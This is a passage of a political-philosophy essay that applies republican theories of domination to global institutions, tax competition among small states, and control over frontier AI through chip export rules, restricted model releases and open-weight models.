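This is a good account of how people without power acquire it, and may well be the only realistic one for people subject to a foreign bank or a distant agency. But they are not free in the meantime, because Bohman's definition requires that citizens be able to *change* the terms of their common life, and a petitioner can only ask for a change. So the minimum has to include a share in the decision as well as the power to start discussion, and someone has to specify who gets that share in which institution. Bohman says that decisional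 status is part of his conception, but he leaves open how deliberation across borders would produce enforceable decisions.

### Whether deliberation can stand up to money

Two other contributors to the symposium thought Bohman relied too much on deliberation. The political theorist Alan Gilbert argued that a rich oligarchy had undermined American democracy, and he put his hopes in cross-border protest movements. Hogan, in *Agency, political economy, and the transnational democratic ideal* (2010), suggested that companies and investors can capture representative government, so that citizens lose the freedom to start deliberation in practice even if they keep it in law. He also thought that a global market in which workers compete for wages might, by its structure, fail the democratic minimum. He asked whether Bohman's theory would therefore require democracy inside firms and limits on private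 property.

Bohman answers that the global market is a product of institutions, many of which democracies created. Workers are open to exploitation because they have no say in those institutions, so he focuses on ending their exclusion. He accepts that they may need to obstruct and organise as well as argue, and compares this to the movement against the slave trade, which campaigned across borders and eventually changed the law. But he thinks protest is too unreliable an influence to replace a lasting role in decisions.

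Elsewhere Bohman includes some economic conditions in the minimum itself. He says that extreme poverty has the same effect as tyranny. In another note to *Introducing democracy across borders*, he adds that a society falls below the threshold when some people have so many more political resources than others that they do not need everyone's cooperation. This standard is much more demanding than a right to raise questions, and it largely answers Hogan's complaint. But many existing democracies probably fail it, which makes it less useful as a first step for people who have little power.

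The garment industry shows what Bohman's approach can achieve. In April 2013 a building full of clothing factories collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, and killed more than 1,100 people. Workers had seen cracks in the walls the day before, but managers ordered them back inside. Within weeks, unions and campaigners in several countries had pressed major Western clothing brands into a legally binding agreement on factory safety. More than 200 companies eventually signed. Unions held as many seats as the companies on the committee that ran it, and could take a brand to arbitration. Through their unions, workers gained a share in decisions that the brands and factory owners had previously made without them. The agreement did not cover wages, on which Bangladesh's factories compete with those in other poor countries for orders.

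## Three tests that pull republican institutions apart

Bangladesh's garment workers won a say over safety but not over wages, because a country that raised wages alone could lose orders to its competitors. Small countries face the same problem when they tax companies. Republicans disagree about the remedy, partly because each remedy controls one kind of power and risks creating another. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni examined this problem in *Republicanism and Global Institutions* (2017) and argued that republicans make three demands of institutions that are hard to meet together, especially above the state. *Taking back control* (Jubb 2023) summarizes these demands.

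### Why the three aims conflict

Republicans want to avoid concentrating power in one place. They also want to bring informal power, such as an investor's, under public rules, and they want citizens to take part in politics and keep watch on those in office.

The first two aims conflict because rules need somebody strong enough to enforce them. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered John D. Rockefeller's Ohio company to leave the Standard Oil trust, which controlled most American oil refining. The business regrouped around a company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. Only the federal government, which was more powerful than the business, managed to break it up, in 1911.

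Dividing public power avoids that danger but gives citizens more to watch. Illinois has almost 7,000 local governments, including districts that exist only to control mosquitoes. None of these can do much harm, but few residents could say who runs them. Jubb describes a similar worry that people will spread their efforts over so many global institutions that they influence none.

Rules and active citizens can also interfere with each other. The rules that restrain a multinational are technical, so judges and regulators apply them and voters have less to decide. Citizens, in turn, can become a power that no rule restrains. In 1856 thousands of San Franciscans who thought their officials corrupt formed a Committee of Vigilance, which tried prisoners itself and hanged four men. Ronzoni worries about something milder, a political culture that becomes moralising, but people living under one may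 also have no defence against it.

### The case for a global republic

Defenders of a global republic would accept more concentrated power to bring states and companies under rules. Martí (2010), in *A global republic to prevent global domination*, argues that only a global republic can protect people everywhere from domination. His republic would have separate branches of government, courts and elected representatives. Its constitution would restrict it more tightly than most national constitutions restrict their governments, and would leave states sovereign over many matters.

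Martí borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's premise that people need politics when they must act together but disagree about how. He thinks the whole world is now in that position. He adds that people can have claims abroad that do not go through their own governments. In the first weeks of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, for example, everyone had a stake in what Mexico did. Martí finds it odd to say that foreigners could only ask their own governments to pressure Mexico, and just as odd to give them a vote on Mexico's domestic affairs. He would have a global agency protect their interest under a common law.

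His tax haven example has held up less well. He wrote that other countries could do nothing to stop tax evasion if a Caribbean island chose to be a tax haven. That same year, the US Congress passed a law that imposed a 30 percent tax on certain payments to foreign banks that would not report their American customers. Within a decade, more than a hundred governments and territories, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, had agreed to exchange bank account information automatically, without a global republic. The United States never joined, so it gets more information than it gives. By republican standards this is a mixed success, because a strong state pushed weaker ones into changing their laws and then exempted itself.

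Wood offers a general argument against relying on powerful states or on voluntary cooperation. He rejects making all countries roughly equal in power because it would mean breaking up large countries against their people's will. He then imagines the best case for a voluntary league, in which every country belongs and sincerely follows republican principles. Members may leave at any time, and none may coerce another. Even then, each country is safe only while the others remain well disposed, much as a slave is safe only while the master is kind.

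Wood's argument applies to Pettit's blocs, though he does not discuss them. A bloc protects a small state only while the other members think doing so is worthwhile, and an election in one of them can change that member's view.

The argument is strong, but Wood's standard may be too high. A constitution also works only while enough officials and soldiers obey it. Overthrowing a constitution is usually harder than leaving a league, but the difference is one of degree, and a league's members could make leaving harder.

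Wood proposes a minimal global state that would protect each country's sovereign liberties and guarantee enough aid that no country had to depend on a single donor. Member states could contest its decisions and would keep almost all other powers. He suggests starting with a group like NATO, whose members would place their armed forces under a common democratic authority. Small neighbours would then want to join for protection, followed by their own neighbours.

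Finland and Sweden behaved roughly as Wood predicts when they applied to NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until March 2024. Wood admits that his new state would at first have power over neighbours with no say in it, and he expects this to pass as long as anyone can join. But the existing members would decide who could join. He also concedes that superpowers would lose the most by joining, which is a serious difficulty because their power most needs a check.

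### The fear of despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant warned that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Martí observes that most republicans still share some version of this fear. He counts Pettit as an exception, but notes that Pettit has also objected that nobody could leave a world state.

American history shows why people need to be able to leave a state. Wood offers the early United States as a model for his global federation. The US Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and in 1850 Congress passed a harsher law to enforce this. Thousands of Black Americans then went to Canada, where the law did not apply. If a global federation made a similar mistake, its victims would have no place outside its jurisdiction to flee to.

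Wood relies on federal limits and the right to contest decisions, and he says the people under the global state would watch it. But the global government could ignore them when they win a challenge. If member states keep enough force to resist it, the strongest of them can also defy its lawful decisions, and weak states are no safer than before. If they give up that force, everyone depends on the global government's soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Citizens of ordinary republics accept that last risk too, but they can move to another country, which people under a global state could not do.

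### How the three views score

On Ronzoni's three tests, a rough scoring would be:

| | Avoids concentrated power | Brings informal power under rules | Keeps citizens active and watchful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statist | Medium | Low | High |
| Transnational | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Global republic | Low | High | Low |

Statists avoid creating a world authority, but they leave the United States and China as powerful as they are. They are weakest on rules, because small states have to persuade large ones to accept them and companies can move to places that have none. Statists do best on citizenship, because parties, elections and most news media are still national, though voters see little of what their ministers agree to abroad.

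Bohman's scheme disperses power most widely. It scores in the middle on rules because courts at several levels can hear a complaint, as European courts did for Kadi and the Dutch nursery, but cannot make an unwilling great power comply. Its mark for citizenship is more debatable. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, argues that citizens can keep watch only if decisions are fairly simple and transparent. She thinks both a complicated multilevel system and a distant world government would fail this condition. Bohman could reply that his system gives people more places to raise a question, but most individuals have no staff to follow several institutions.

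A global republic scores well on rules only if it works as planned. If large companies captured its regulators, it would give legal force to the corporate power it was meant to control. Its citizens would at least know which government to watch, but they would have little direct contact with their representatives, since a world parliament of 800 members would have one for roughly every ten million people.

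### A company threatens four small countries

Suppose four small countries each tax company profits at 25 percent. A multinational has a similar factory in each, and each factory makes a taxable profit of $200 million a year, so each government collects $50 million. The company says it will close its factory in any country that does not cut the rate to 15 percent, and move the work to those that do.

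A government that cuts the rate still collects $30 million, while one that refuses when the others cut loses the whole $50 million and the factory jobs. If all four cut it, they lose a combined $80 million a year even though no factory has moved. The full loss is probably larger, since every other company in those countries pays the lower rate too.

The company's threat can put more pressure on a small country than a customer's threat to shop elsewhere puts on a shop, because a shop usually has other customers, while a small country may depend on a handful of firms. In recent years, ten corporate groups have paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. Ronzoni adds that such a company often does not need to make the threat.

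On Pettit's account, the company dominates the four peoples and, through them, their citizens. Those citizens can vote for a new hospital and find that no party can pay for it. The same threat can also stop a government from raising labour standards, which gives factory workers a further complaint.

The four countries also have power over one another, since any of them could cut its rate first and attract the others' factories. *Fiscal Self-Determination*, a conference paper, treats tax competition as a form of domination whatever its effect on the distribution of income. That seems doubtful among four equally exposed countries, because each has the same power over the others. The claim is more plausible when the competitor is a tax haven with no factories of its own to lose.

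Domination is harder to diagnose if 300 investors, each deciding separately to leave, replace the company, because Pettit holds that only agents can dominate. Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, thinks the investors can still dominate. In his example, the owners of two chemical plants on a river each plan to release waste that is harmless alone but poisonous when mixed with the other's. A fisherman downstream has to pay one of the owners $1,000 a month to hold back. Neither owner could extract the money without the other's plant, and they need not know of each other, but the fisherman's livelihood still depends on people he cannot control.

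Jaarte is surely right that the fisherman has a complaint, but it is less clear that the complaint is one of domination. Customers who drift away from a bakery can also ruin the baker without intending to, and few people would call them his masters. The answer affects the remedy less than one might expect. A government can bargain with one company but not with 300 investors who have agreed on nothing, so it has to change what the investors gain by leaving. A common minimum tax does this for both the investors and a single company.

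Statists would have governments agree on such a minimum and answer for it to their parliaments. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. If a company pays only 9 percent in one country, its home country can collect the other 6 points, so the company gains little from the low rate. That agreement would not help the four countries, because the company is asking for exactly that rate. They would need a higher minimum of their own, and the company might then go to a fifth country.

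A strong state can also demand an exemption. In 2025 the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied parts of the agreement to American companies. That June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt multinationals based in the US from the main cross-border rules, and the wider group of countries did the same in January 2026. This supports Wood's view that voluntary cooperation protects weak states only as long as strong ones allow it.

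A transnational republican would let unions and residents in the four countries bring the company's demand to a common forum, which could make the company and the governments explain themselves in public. Publicity has worked before. In November 2014, journalists from many countries published secret tax rulings that Luxembourg had given to more than 300 companies, and the next year EU governments agreed to exchange such rulings automatically.

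But a company with no secrets left can still leave. The workers' interests also conflict, because when one factory closes, the others gain work. And a forum that deals only with this tax would not have to find the money for hospitals. This difficulty underlies Bellamy's dilemma for transnational schemes.

A global republic could tax the company's worldwide profit and divide it among countries by a formula, as American states do with the profits of companies that operate in several of them. If the formula depended on where customers lived, moving a factory would not change the company's tax bill, so threatening to move it would be pointless.

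The danger is that countries with many consumers would vote for this formula. If the four countries had all the company's factories but only 4 percent of its sales, they could tax $32 million of its $800 million profit. At a 25 percent rate they would collect $8 million in total, compared with $200 million before the threat and $120 million after giving in to it. They would be safe from the company's threat but would have far less revenue, and they could not leave the republic that had outvoted them.

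### Thin but hard regulation

Ronzoni prefers *thin but hard* regulation. Global bodies would have only one task, protecting states from outside domination, but their decisions on that task would be binding. The guidelines for multinationals issued by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, are closer to the opposite. They cover topics ranging from wages to bribery but do not bind companies.

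The EU has much broader powers than Ronzoni would give a global body, but it once used them in roughly the way she has in mind. In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple an unfair tax advantage and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion. Ireland fought the order alongside Apple until both lost in September 2024. A regulator that waited for the dominated state to complain would not have acted. To protect other countries from tax competition, the Commission had to overrule the government that was supposed to collect the tax.

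The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, objects that a minimum tax rate takes a core democratic choice away from states. It also makes the familiar argument that competition encourages governments to provide good public services. The first objection has some force for a remote island that can offer investors little besides low taxes. Ronzoni could answer that voters in the four countries had already lost their choice of 25 percent, and that a minimum at that level would restore it. But that minimum would override a fifth country's vote for 10 percent.

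Keeping such a regulator's powers narrow would also be difficult. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer grew to use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. Almost any national policy affects other countries in some way, so judges could stretch "outside domination" just as far. Countries would need a way to object when that happened, without being able to block every ruling they disliked.

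### Laborde and Ronzoni's republican internationalism

Before this, the political theorist Cécile Laborde and Ronzoni had set out a broader programme, *republican internationalism*, in *What is a Free State?* (2016). Jubb lists five instruments it uses to protect states. In the tax case, *counter-power* could mean the four countries bargaining together, and *redistribution* could make them less dependent on one employer. *Democratisation* would give them more say in the bodies that write tax rules, and *constitutionalisation* would set legal limits that bind strong states too. *Regulation* would apply to the company itself.

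Jubb finds this more promising than a simple choice between the state and world citizenship, but he thinks it overlooks how international bodies affect domestic politics. He draws on the political scientist Peter Mair, who described a vicious circle in the EU. Politicians moved decisions to European bodies, so national elections decided less and voters lost interest. Party loyalties weakened, governments became less stable, and politicians moved still more decisions out of voters' reach. A global tax regulator could start the same process, even if it was meant to protect national democracy.

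Ronzoni also cites Mair, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that democracies have become hollow because governments have to impress investors, and that only common rules can free governments to serve their voters. Both accounts are plausible, and which one applies probably depends on the rule. A minimum tax leaves voters free to choose any higher rate and makes that choice more realistic, whereas the EU's balanced-budget treaty narrowed their choices. So a thin regulator could check whether each proposed rule would give voters more to decide in national elections.

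Somebody would also have to campaign for such a regulator, and Ronzoni is cautiously hopeful that people in different countries would support one another while keeping their main loyalty to their own country. In a 2017 survey that offered four metaphors for the union, EU citizens chose an apartment building, where neighbours have separate homes but share the upkeep, more often than a common home or either of the other two. This is weak evidence, since choosing a metaphor requires no sacrifice.

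Her historical example is better. Nineteenth-century republicans in many countries helped one another against Europe's monarchies, and most wanted to end up with separate republics. But in 1848 and 1849 Hungarian revolutionaries fought both the Austrian emperor and the Croats, Serbs and Romanians who had national claims within Hungary's borders. Small countries that want the same factories could turn against one another in a similar way. Ronzoni's suggestion that allied parties campaign on the same pledge, such as a global minimum tax, might help, because voters in each country could see that others were making the same commitment.

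### Whether the middle positions are still statist

According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, republican internationalists defend states as the only setting in which citizens can be free. This slightly overstates Ronzoni's view, since she calls existing states, despite their flaws, the best approximation we have. Still, she wants global institutions mainly so that peoples can govern themselves at home, and to that extent she is a statist.

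Statist republicans want states to control the bodies through which they cooperate, but Ronzoni's regulator could bind a state that disagreed. Jubb therefore describes her view as internationalist in its morality but supranational in its institutions. Ronzoni leaves open whether her proposal is a new model or a very thin kind of federalism.

It is also close to Wood's minimal state, which would likewise protect countries from one another and leave most other matters to them. The main differences are that Wood's state would command armed forces and its members could not freely leave. A thin regulator without those powers might have as much trouble restraining the United States as the International Court of Justice did.

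Agreement about values does not settle these questions. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, argues that republicans should treat poverty and inequality as equally pressing at home and abroad. He also accepts that for now there is no feasible alternative to a system of states, so he combines a cosmopolitan view of our duties with fairly conventional institutions. *A normative foundation for statism* defends the state by arguing that sovereign authority acts on people directly, which gives fellow citizens claims to equality that foreigners do not have. Unlike the claim that there is no feasible alternative, this argument would still give a reason to favour states if a world government became possible.

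| Kind of disagreement | Question | Statist | Transnational | Global republic | Thin but hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | What makes people unfree? | Others hold power over them that they do not control | They can only respond to what others begin | As for statists | As for statists |
| Value | In what capacity should people be free? | As members of a self-governing people | As members of several peoples and of humanity | As individuals and as members of states | As members of a self-governing people |
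| Institutional design | Who may bind a state that disagrees? | Normally nobody, unless it has agreed to the procedure | Several bodies, each in its own field | A global government limited by a constitution | A global body, only to prevent outside domination |
| Institutional design | Where do citizens act? | In national politics | In any people they belong to | In national and global politics | In national politics, with allies abroad |
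| Feasibility | What has to happen first? | Weak states must stay united | Citizens must be able to use many institutions | Great powers must accept a common government | Great powers must obey rulings in one narrow field |

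## Whether the few who control advanced AI dominate everyone else

A company that threatens to close a factory has power over a small country that needs it. A few American companies and the American and Chinese governments control most advanced AI, which many countries are starting to need too. Being ahead does not by itself let them dominate others. Switzerland makes better watches than its neighbours, but this gives it no power over them. Whether AI is different depends on what its owners could do to other people and how easily those people could get it elsewhere.

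### Who makes the strongest models and who owns the chips

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models on public sale. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on this index in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. Within days, Epoch found that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied the record. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Google led a different index in late October, with 59 points for Gemini 4 Carbon against 58 for Anthropic and 57 for OpenAI.

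The United States also has most of the chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, has gone there since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute chipmakers have sold since 2022.

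These shares are only a rough guide to power over frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Most developers of frontier models also do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a company can have the best model and still depend on chips that others own.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a few months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between each open-weight model's release and the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Raschka adds that companies may have reached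 these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap may be wider. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Companies sometimes restrict a new model to chosen users. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams, saying it wanted feedback and better safeguards before a general release. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it too.

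### When withholding something is interference

An agent dominates people only if it has uncontrolled power over choices that matter to them. Its power depends on how hard it is for them to leave, since a threat to withhold something is weak if they can get it elsewhere. Lovett goes further and makes dependence, which he measures by how hard it is to leave, a separate condition of domination.

Tariffs and invasions clearly interfere with people, but it is not obvious that refusing to sell an AI model does, because the refusal takes nothing away from people who never had it. Pettit has argued, though, that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine does interfere with the customer. Whether a refusal counts as interference then depends largely on what people could normally expect. A company that has never sold its model in Bolivia hardly interferes with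 Bolivians, but a company would interfere with them if it withdrew a model that their hospitals had come to rely on.

### One state over another: the rule on rented chips

American export controls stop Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips, but for years they could rent them in other countries' data centres. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that rented and smuggled chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule restricted such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained the rule's terms to clients in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

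Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs an American licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres for training frontier models hold many thousands. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

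The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the American government fears that some would end up in China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as long as the seller reports the transaction. So a Malaysian company needs the American government's permission to get these chips for an AI data centre in Johor, but a qualifying American company does not.

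By republican standards, these five countries have a stronger complaint than China. The United States can decide whether their companies get the chips and whom those companies may rent them to, which matters a great deal to a country that wants its own AI industry. The five countries' citizens have no control over these decisions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. All three answer to the American president. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, but a comment from a Brazilian, for example, would not be binding.

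Foreign governments have some influence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. But allies could only persuade the administration, and eighteen months later it brought in new licences for five countries.

Buyers would find it hard to get advanced chips without American permission. American rules also cover many chips that other countries make with American technology, and China, the main alternative supplier, is short of advanced chips itself.

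China is in a different position because it can hurt the United States in return. According to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), it has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China's government also causes part of the country's chip shortage. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports. Pettit's premise about representative states does not protect China, because Chinese citizens do not control their state, but Gädeke's wider premise would.

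### Whether the danger justifies the rule

The American government would say it is limiting a dangerous liberty. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using rented chips to get around existing controls on sensitive technology.

There is good evidence that companies get around export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) finds that the gap fits a pattern of smuggling.

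There is also evidence that the models are dangerous. Epoch tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model, working alone, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A web page it built could read files from a visitor's computer.

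Pettit's idea of sovereign liberties allows limits on such dangers, but the limits have to apply to *every* people. Americans and the Chinese therefore either both have a sovereign liberty to train frontier models or both lack it, depending on whether the world would be safe with every country training them. A rule that restrains only China needs a further reason, perhaps that the Chinese government would use advanced AI to dominate its own people or its neighbours. Many republicans would find that plausible, but the United States is making this judgement alone, and about its main rival.

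The exemption for American companies raises a similar doubt. It has a security rationale, because American courts can reach an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives American companies an advantage in five foreign markets. A Malaysian company that lost a contract because of the exemption would have reason to suspect that the rule was meant to favor its American competitors, rather than accept the loss as tough luck.

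Even if the American government is right about the danger and every detail of the rule is sensible, republicans would still object that nobody outside the United States could overturn the rule if it were foolish. So the United States can be justified in using the rule to limit China and still dominate Malaysia through it.

### Companies over governments

Google's choice of which security teams could use Carbon first mattered to governments, because a national cybersecurity agency wants the best models so that it can find weaknesses before attackers do. Citizens of the countries that Google passed over had no say in the choice. But it is hard to call this domination, because the restriction lasted less than two weeks and an agency that Google turned away could have gone to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models were only a point or two behind. It would be domination if Google were the only supplier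 and the restriction lasted for years.

A company gains power when a country's public life comes to depend on its product. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes how Myanmar's army used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya. Facebook's executives were left to decide whether to block the posts, and the Rohingya had no way to hold them to account. Another of Hamilton's examples fits less well, because the government had power over the company. The social network X censored posts before a Turkish election because Turkey's leaders demanded it, and voters were subject to both the government and the company.

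Governments could become just as dependent on frontier AI. A tax office that rebuilt its work around one company's model would have little choice when the contract came up for renewal. It could ask other companies for offers, but so few actors own compute that several of those companies might rent it from the same owner.

### Companies over the people who use their systems

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) argues that AI already dominates every citizen of a modern digital society. Every citizen has certain basic liberties, which people need to function as equals. These liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. Maas blames an "innovation-friendly" approach to technology, which wider social and economic structures make possible.

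The conclusion seems too sweeping. Maas treats domination as a relation between the AI and the person, but for Pettit only an agent can dominate. When a bank uses a program to score loan applications, the agent is the bank, because the program has no purposes of its own. Regulation is also more effective in some places than in others. EU law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to review them, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that these decisions can include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. A rejected applicant in Berlin who knows her rights therefore has some control over the decision. Maas's description fits an applicant much better if she has no such right and no other bank to turn to.

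The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that automation can reduce domination, provided that citizens can challenge the results. They reason that a program has no will of its own and can replace an official's moods and prejudices with a rule.

Hamilton is more worried about influence over what people do and think. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, yet he changes his behaviour because of what the advertising system might do. Hamilton admits the stakes are low. In a more serious example, Victor Miller ran for mayor in Wyoming in 2024 and wanted a chatbot based on ChatGPT to do the governing. OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton overstates this by treating it as a company removing a candidate from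 the ballot, since Miller stayed on the ballot and lost. But OpenAI did decide what a candidate could offer voters, without giving them a say.

Users can leave a platform, but Hamilton argues that leaving carries "extreme costs", since companies like Google collect data through the email and document storage that people need for work. This argument fits email and social networks better than chatbots, because people can switch from Claude to ChatGPT without bringing their friends along. Switching gets harder, though, if a chatbot holds years of their notes or their employer chooses it for them. Hamilton also points out that people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its remaining users helped to elect. This is true, but it applies equally to newspapers and television, which Hamilton accepts.

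### Governments over companies

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to its model Claude Mythos 5 because of national security risks (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). The order also covered Claude Fable 5. Some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions that the government trusted. Fable 5 was still restricted then (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026), but by September Anthropic was selling a successor to the public.

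Republican theorists want governments to be able to restrain companies like Anthropic, as long as the public controls how they do it. Americans can vote out the administration that gave the order, and Anthropic can go to court. How much control these options gave them depends on whether the government was applying known standards or deciding case by case whom to trust. The roughly 450 million Europeans whom ENISA serves could not vote on the order and had little prospect of challenging it. The order could therefore be ordinary regulation for Americans but domination for Europeans.

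The episode also shows that competition among AI companies offers limited protection against domination. A European agency that distrusts Anthropic can buy from OpenAI or Google, but the US government can give orders to all three.

Moonshot needs Beijing's approval to import chips, and the American rule threatens its access to the chips it rents abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. This forecast describes the worst case, and a company facing new controls may have reasons to exaggerate or hide the damage.

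Meanwhile, American companies are putting pressure on Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times reports that this is partly why Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Refusing to be copied does not look like domination, because copying cannot be a basic liberty when not everyone can live by it and somebody has to make the original.

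The chip rule could also hurt everyone who relies on Moonshot's free models. On Raschka's measure, an open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Suppose only Moonshot's models count and each is 64 days behind when it comes out. The best open-weight model would then be at most about 8 months behind if releases were six months apart, and at most about 14 months behind if they were a year apart. Other companies' releases would shorten these gaps. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder figure of up to nine months for Chinese models in general.

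### Open-weight models as a way out

Owners of advanced AI have little power over people who can easily manage without them. Someone who dislikes all three leading companies can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo or Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October. Once people have a model's files, neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely. Downloading a model therefore protects people from having it taken away, the case that most resembles the pharmacist's refusal.

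People already use open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. They add that Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers' software at the end of March. A ministry that wants to translate forms or answer routine letters would lose little by using a model that is six months old.

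The American government has also removed one obstacle, an export-control category for some model weights. The January 2025 scheme had created the category, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolished it.

But downloading a model is easier than running it. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and a model that big needs a server full of advanced chips. A company in Kuala Lumpur could download Kimi for free and still need an American licence to buy the machines to run it. The company could rent the machines from an American firm instead, but that would bring it back under American control.

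The delay also matters more in some fields than others. An agency that defends hospitals against hackers cannot wait six months, particularly when the hackers can download the same models. Every improvement in open-weight models makes people less dependent on the leading companies but also gives attackers better tools.

Nobody has a right to the next open-weight release, so users depend on developers' goodwill for anything new. Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral publish their weights because it suits them, and each could stop. Their users would then keep the old models but fall a little further behind each month.

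The case for calling this domination is therefore strongest for the American government's power over countries that need its chips. It is weaker for the power of AI companies, as long as they compete and open-weight models stay close behind.

### What would tell a lead from domination

An actor can dominate others without using its power, so a year without new restrictions would be weak evidence that no one is dominated. Seeing what happens when a weaker party refuses or objects would be more informative.

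| Relation | Would suggest domination | Would suggest only a lead |
|---|---|---|
| State over state | The United States changes the chip rule for its own companies but not for Brazil or Malaysia | The five countries win changes, or replace American chips at modest cost |
| Company over state | An agency accepts bad terms because no other model will do | Restricted releases last a few weeks and rivals soon match them |
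| Company over person | People cannot contest a decision or use another provider | People win appeals and switch providers easily |
| State over company | Officials decide case by case who may have a model, and foreigners get no hearing | Courts apply published standards, and foreign users can challenge an order |

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models matters for all four relations. If new ones still come out two to six months behind at the end of 2027, after a year of the chip rule, they will remain a good way out. If the gap has grown to a year or more, they will no longer be a way out for anyone whose work depends on having a recent model.

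People who live under another's power also tend to adjust before they are ordered to. In the week after the American rule took effect, The Business Times ran headlines about Asian data centres seeking American clients to replace Chinese ones, and Malaysia's plan to put its data centres on alert over companies on American blacklists. Some of this was ordinary compliance with a rule already in force, but the deadline for existing contracts was still almost three months away. A government that warns its own companies about another country's blacklist acts much like ministers who drop a bill before a neighbouring country has objected.

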